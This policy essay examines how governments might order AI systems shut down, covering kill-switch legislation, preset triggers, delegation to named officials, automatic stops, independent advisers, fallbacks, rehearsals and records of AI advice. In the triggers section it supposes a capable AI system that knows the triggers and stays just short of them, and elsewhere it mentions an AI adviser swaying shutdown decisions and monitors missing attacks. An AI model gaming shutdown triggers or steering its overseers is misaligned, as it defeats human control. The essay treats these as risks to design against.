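*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, Lawfare, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. Rozenshtein, also writing in Lawfare, objected to the lack of a standard for stopping a model. Without one, an official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop one that belongs to a competitor or a critic.

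Political misuse of the power to stop an AI system is easy to imagine, since a federal judge found in the dispute over Claude that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The public might not object at first if a president shut down an enemy's company in the name of safety. Frazier cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

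Misuse would also make the power less useful in a real emergency. Some Pentagon staff delayed replacing Claude partly because they expected the quarrel to pass. If officials and engineers come to see shutdown orders as political, they may delay carrying out the next one, expecting it to be withdrawn. Limits on the power therefore protect a leader's ability to get a shutdown order obeyed, as well as protecting the companies.

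The AI Kill Switch Act puts most of its checks after the order. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered, and the company has 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. This sequence is right when a needless stop would interrupt service for a few days and a late one could be disastrous. However, it gives little protection to a small customer that could go out of business before the court rules.

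A power to stop AI systems could also attract criminals. TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, told Computer Weekly that a shutdown button at every major AI company would be a target for anyone who wanted to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. Companies can already turn off models they run themselves, so the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes too far in claiming that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. But a forged government order is a real danger. American presidents read out a code before a nuclear launch to guard against the same danger, and a shutdown order would need an equally quick way to prove who gave it.

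### Promises of human control

Burnham's call resembles promises that nuclear-armed states have already made. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France accepted similar wording that year. The 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was narrower, affirming only that humans should control the decision itself.

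Critics object that such promises do not restrict AI advice. Shanahan, one of these critics, expects AI to shape what leaders know even if every government keeps its promise. The objection fully applies to the agreement between Biden and Xi, but slightly less to the 2022 promise, because "informing" a decision must include advice. Still, an officer who skimmed an AI summary and forwarded it would arguably satisfy that wording.

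A similar promise would do even less for shutdown, because a leader who never gives a necessary order after a reassuring briefing has still kept full human control of the decision. An absolute rule that a human must approve every important action could do harm by forbidding one machine to stop another without approval. It would be better to require human approval for restarting a system after an emergency stop, since restarting could bring the danger back.

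### Triggers agreed in advance

If leaders decide in advance what evidence calls for a shutdown, an AI adviser has less room to influence the threshold during the emergency. Having a rule also makes the order easier to defend afterwards, because the leader can show that she adopted it when nobody was pressing her. Bureau of AI argues that this matters more than the legal power to order a shutdown, which a single sentence of law can create.

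NORAD's rules for its warning conferences worked this way, so a duty officer who saw something worrying on a screen did not have to work out whom to wake. RYaN's danger line shows the risk of this approach, because a precise number can rest on an unsupported belief.

How much protection a trigger gives depends on its wording. A trigger that reads "The AI adviser rates the danger as severe" would give the adviser control of the order. Less is left to the adviser's judgement if the trigger is "Engineers have found a copy of the model on a machine where it has no permission to run", and a person can check it. But a new kind of emergency may not match any trigger, and officials may take that as permission to wait. A capable system that knew the triggers might also stay just short of meeting them. Triggers should therefore oblige a leader to act or explain why she hasn't, without stopping her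 from acting on other evidence. Marlin calls detection "the real bottleneck", and triggers do nothing about a danger that nobody has noticed.

### Predelegation to named officials

A head of government may be asleep, on an aircraft, or surrounded by people with reasons to delay. If a few named officials were permitted to stop an AI system under stated conditions, they could act without waiting for the leader. This would also take the decision away from a leader attached to a particular AI project.

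A needless shutdown is usually reversible, so the case for predelegation is stronger here than it was for nuclear weapons. Suppose each alert has a 5 per cent chance of being real, a catastrophe does 1,000 units of harm, and stopping the system does 10. A leader takes six hours to decide and never makes a mistake, but by then a shutdown can prevent only half the harm from a catastrophe. Each real alert then results in 510 units of harm, including the 10 from the shutdown, which averages 25.5 across all alerts. If an official instead stops the system immediately at every alert, the average is 10.

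If dependence has raised the loss from stopping to 100, the official loses 100 per alert and the slow leader only 30. Their losses are equal when the loss from stopping is about 26. This suggests letting officials stop one agent, one account or one company's test runs on their own authority, while leaving the leader to decide whether to cut off a model that hospitals or armed forces rely on.

Old permissions that nobody reviews can be dangerous, as the "Furtherance" orders were. A shutdown permission should expire after a year or so unless the leader renews it, because by then the model it covers may be running a water system. Delegation also moves the problem of deference down the hierarchy, since the official on duty will probably read AI summaries too, perhaps at three in the morning and with less experience than the leader's own staff.

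### Automatic stopping

OpenAI wants shutdown procedures that work without a human decision when problems are severe. An automatic stop doesn't depend on a person who could be flattered, worn down or worried about their career. People's tendency to do nothing also becomes helpful, because the system stays off until somebody acts.

Governments have good reason to refuse automatic nuclear launch, but they have long accepted automatic precautions. The command aircraft that took off needlessly in June 1980 did no lasting harm, because it could land again. Stopping a company's test agents is also a precaution that can be reversed.

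Suddenly stopping a model that controls hospital equipment is not safe, so automatic rules should apply only where people have checked that a sudden stop is safe. They should also not apply to weapons in use, where an enemy could trigger a stop on purpose. Like Skitka's students, engineers might stop looking for problems if they believed a machine would catch any serious one. If that machine missed half of all attacks, as Anthropic's monitors did in its test, the company could end up less safe than before.

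### Advice from independent people and systems

An independent source protects against an adviser with a stake in the answer and against several advisers making the same mistake. It could be a model from another developer, an outside laboratory, or a group of officials who work from raw reports and have not used the AI adviser. The officials may be the most valuable, since people who have used an AI system can carry its errors into their later judgements.

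When NORAD's sources disagreed in November 1979, officers rightly believed the one that showed no attack. When advisers disagree about a shutdown, a leader should usually believe the one that reports danger. Suppose two independent advisers each catch half of all real dangers and each raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe cases. If the leader acts only when both raise an alarm, she catches a quarter of real dangers and almost never stops a safe system. If she acts when either does, she catches three-quarters, with false alarms in nearly 10 per cent of safe cases. Assume a 5 per cent chance of danger and the usual losses of 1,000 for a missed danger and 10 for a shutdown. The average loss is then about 38 if she requires both alarms and 14 if she acts on either. Waiting for agreement is better only if a shutdown causes a much larger loss.

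Auditors find it hard to stay independent of the AI laboratories they evaluate. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. California's advisers suggest licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those that lose their independence, and perhaps having the state assign auditors to companies. Lost Coast Outpost lists these proposals alongside the shutdown power.

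Governments can put pressure on advisers too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked staff at the US centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to one of its offices. This could get a warning to the president faster, but staff who know what the White House wants to hear may start leaving things out, as the KGB's officers in London did.

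### Spare suppliers and manual fallback

Independent advice cannot help a leader who correctly concludes that stopping the system would do too much damage. She needs another way to get the work done, such as a second supplier, an older system, or staff who can do it by hand for a few days.

A fallback would make it easier to order an AI system stopped, because that cautious choice would not leave the country helpless. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the missile submarine, which lets a president wait for better information without losing the power to retaliate.

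A fallback is expensive, though, and its benefit is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, stopping the system would cost 100, so the leader would wait and accept an expected loss of 50. If a fallback cut the cost of stopping to 20, she would stop the system, and the fallback would be worth 30 in that emergency. If such an emergency comes once in ten years, the fallback is worth only 3 a year. A finance ministry would face the bill every year, perhaps without ever seeing the benefit. But spare suppliers also help with ordinary outages and price negotiations, and the Pentagon wanted alternatives to Claude for reasons unrelated to loss of control.

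The AI Kill Switch Act mentions moving work to "a backup system or an earlier version". An earlier version is cheaper, but it may have the same flaw as the suspect model and could run in the same data centre. A second supplier is little better if it rents computers from the same cloud company. For the most important services, at least one fallback should involve no AI, even if it can handle only the most urgent tenth of the work.

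### Rehearsals

A rehearsal would show whether a fallback that nobody has used for three years still works and whether the engineer on the contact list has left. It should run from the first report to proof that the system has stopped. Somebody should time each step, and the leader or her deputy should take part. California's recommendation that developers demonstrate they can shut a model down would cover only the middle of that sequence.

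Some exercises should include an AI summary that misses the danger. A lecture on automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since training did not help the students in Skitka's study notice events that the automated aid failed to report. Officials who have accepted a false all-clear in an exercise, and then found the danger described in the raw reports, might be more willing to read those reports next time, though nobody seems to have tested this.

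Tests and rehearsals can cause false alarms, as they did at NORAD in 1979 and during Able Archer. A shutdown exercise could lead a company to cut off real customers, or convince another government that an emergency had begun, so organisers should label exercise messages clearly and warn those who might misread them. Successful rehearsals can also create false confidence, because even if one order in ten would fail in practice, ten rehearsals in a row would all succeed about 35 per cent of the time.

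### Records of AI advice

Members of Congress could not establish what Trump had asked Grok because they had no record of the conversation. Governments should keep records of the questions that leaders and their staffs ask AI advisers, the answers, and which model version gave them. Bryson recommends showing the question on the briefing, which would also help during the emergency.

The AI Kill Switch Act would preserve the suspect model's weights and records, but it does not mention the advice behind the secretary's decision. It would require a report to Congress only after an order. A secretary who stops a system would therefore face a report, an audit and perhaps a court case, while one who waits after reading a reassuring summary would have nothing to explain. This would make waiting even safer for the secretary's career than it already is. A better rule would require a short record of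 the estimated danger and the reasons for the secretary's choice whenever an alert reached the secretary, even if no order followed.

Kennedy's tapes show how much a record can reveal about advice, but his advisers did not know he was recording them. Officials who know that an inquiry may read every prompt could stop asking awkward questions, or ask them on a private telephone. An enemy or a hostile AI system that stole the archive would also learn what evidence had failed to persuade the government. Sealing the records for some years and limiting who can open them would reduce both problems, but an inquiry into a missed shutdown would need access within weeks.
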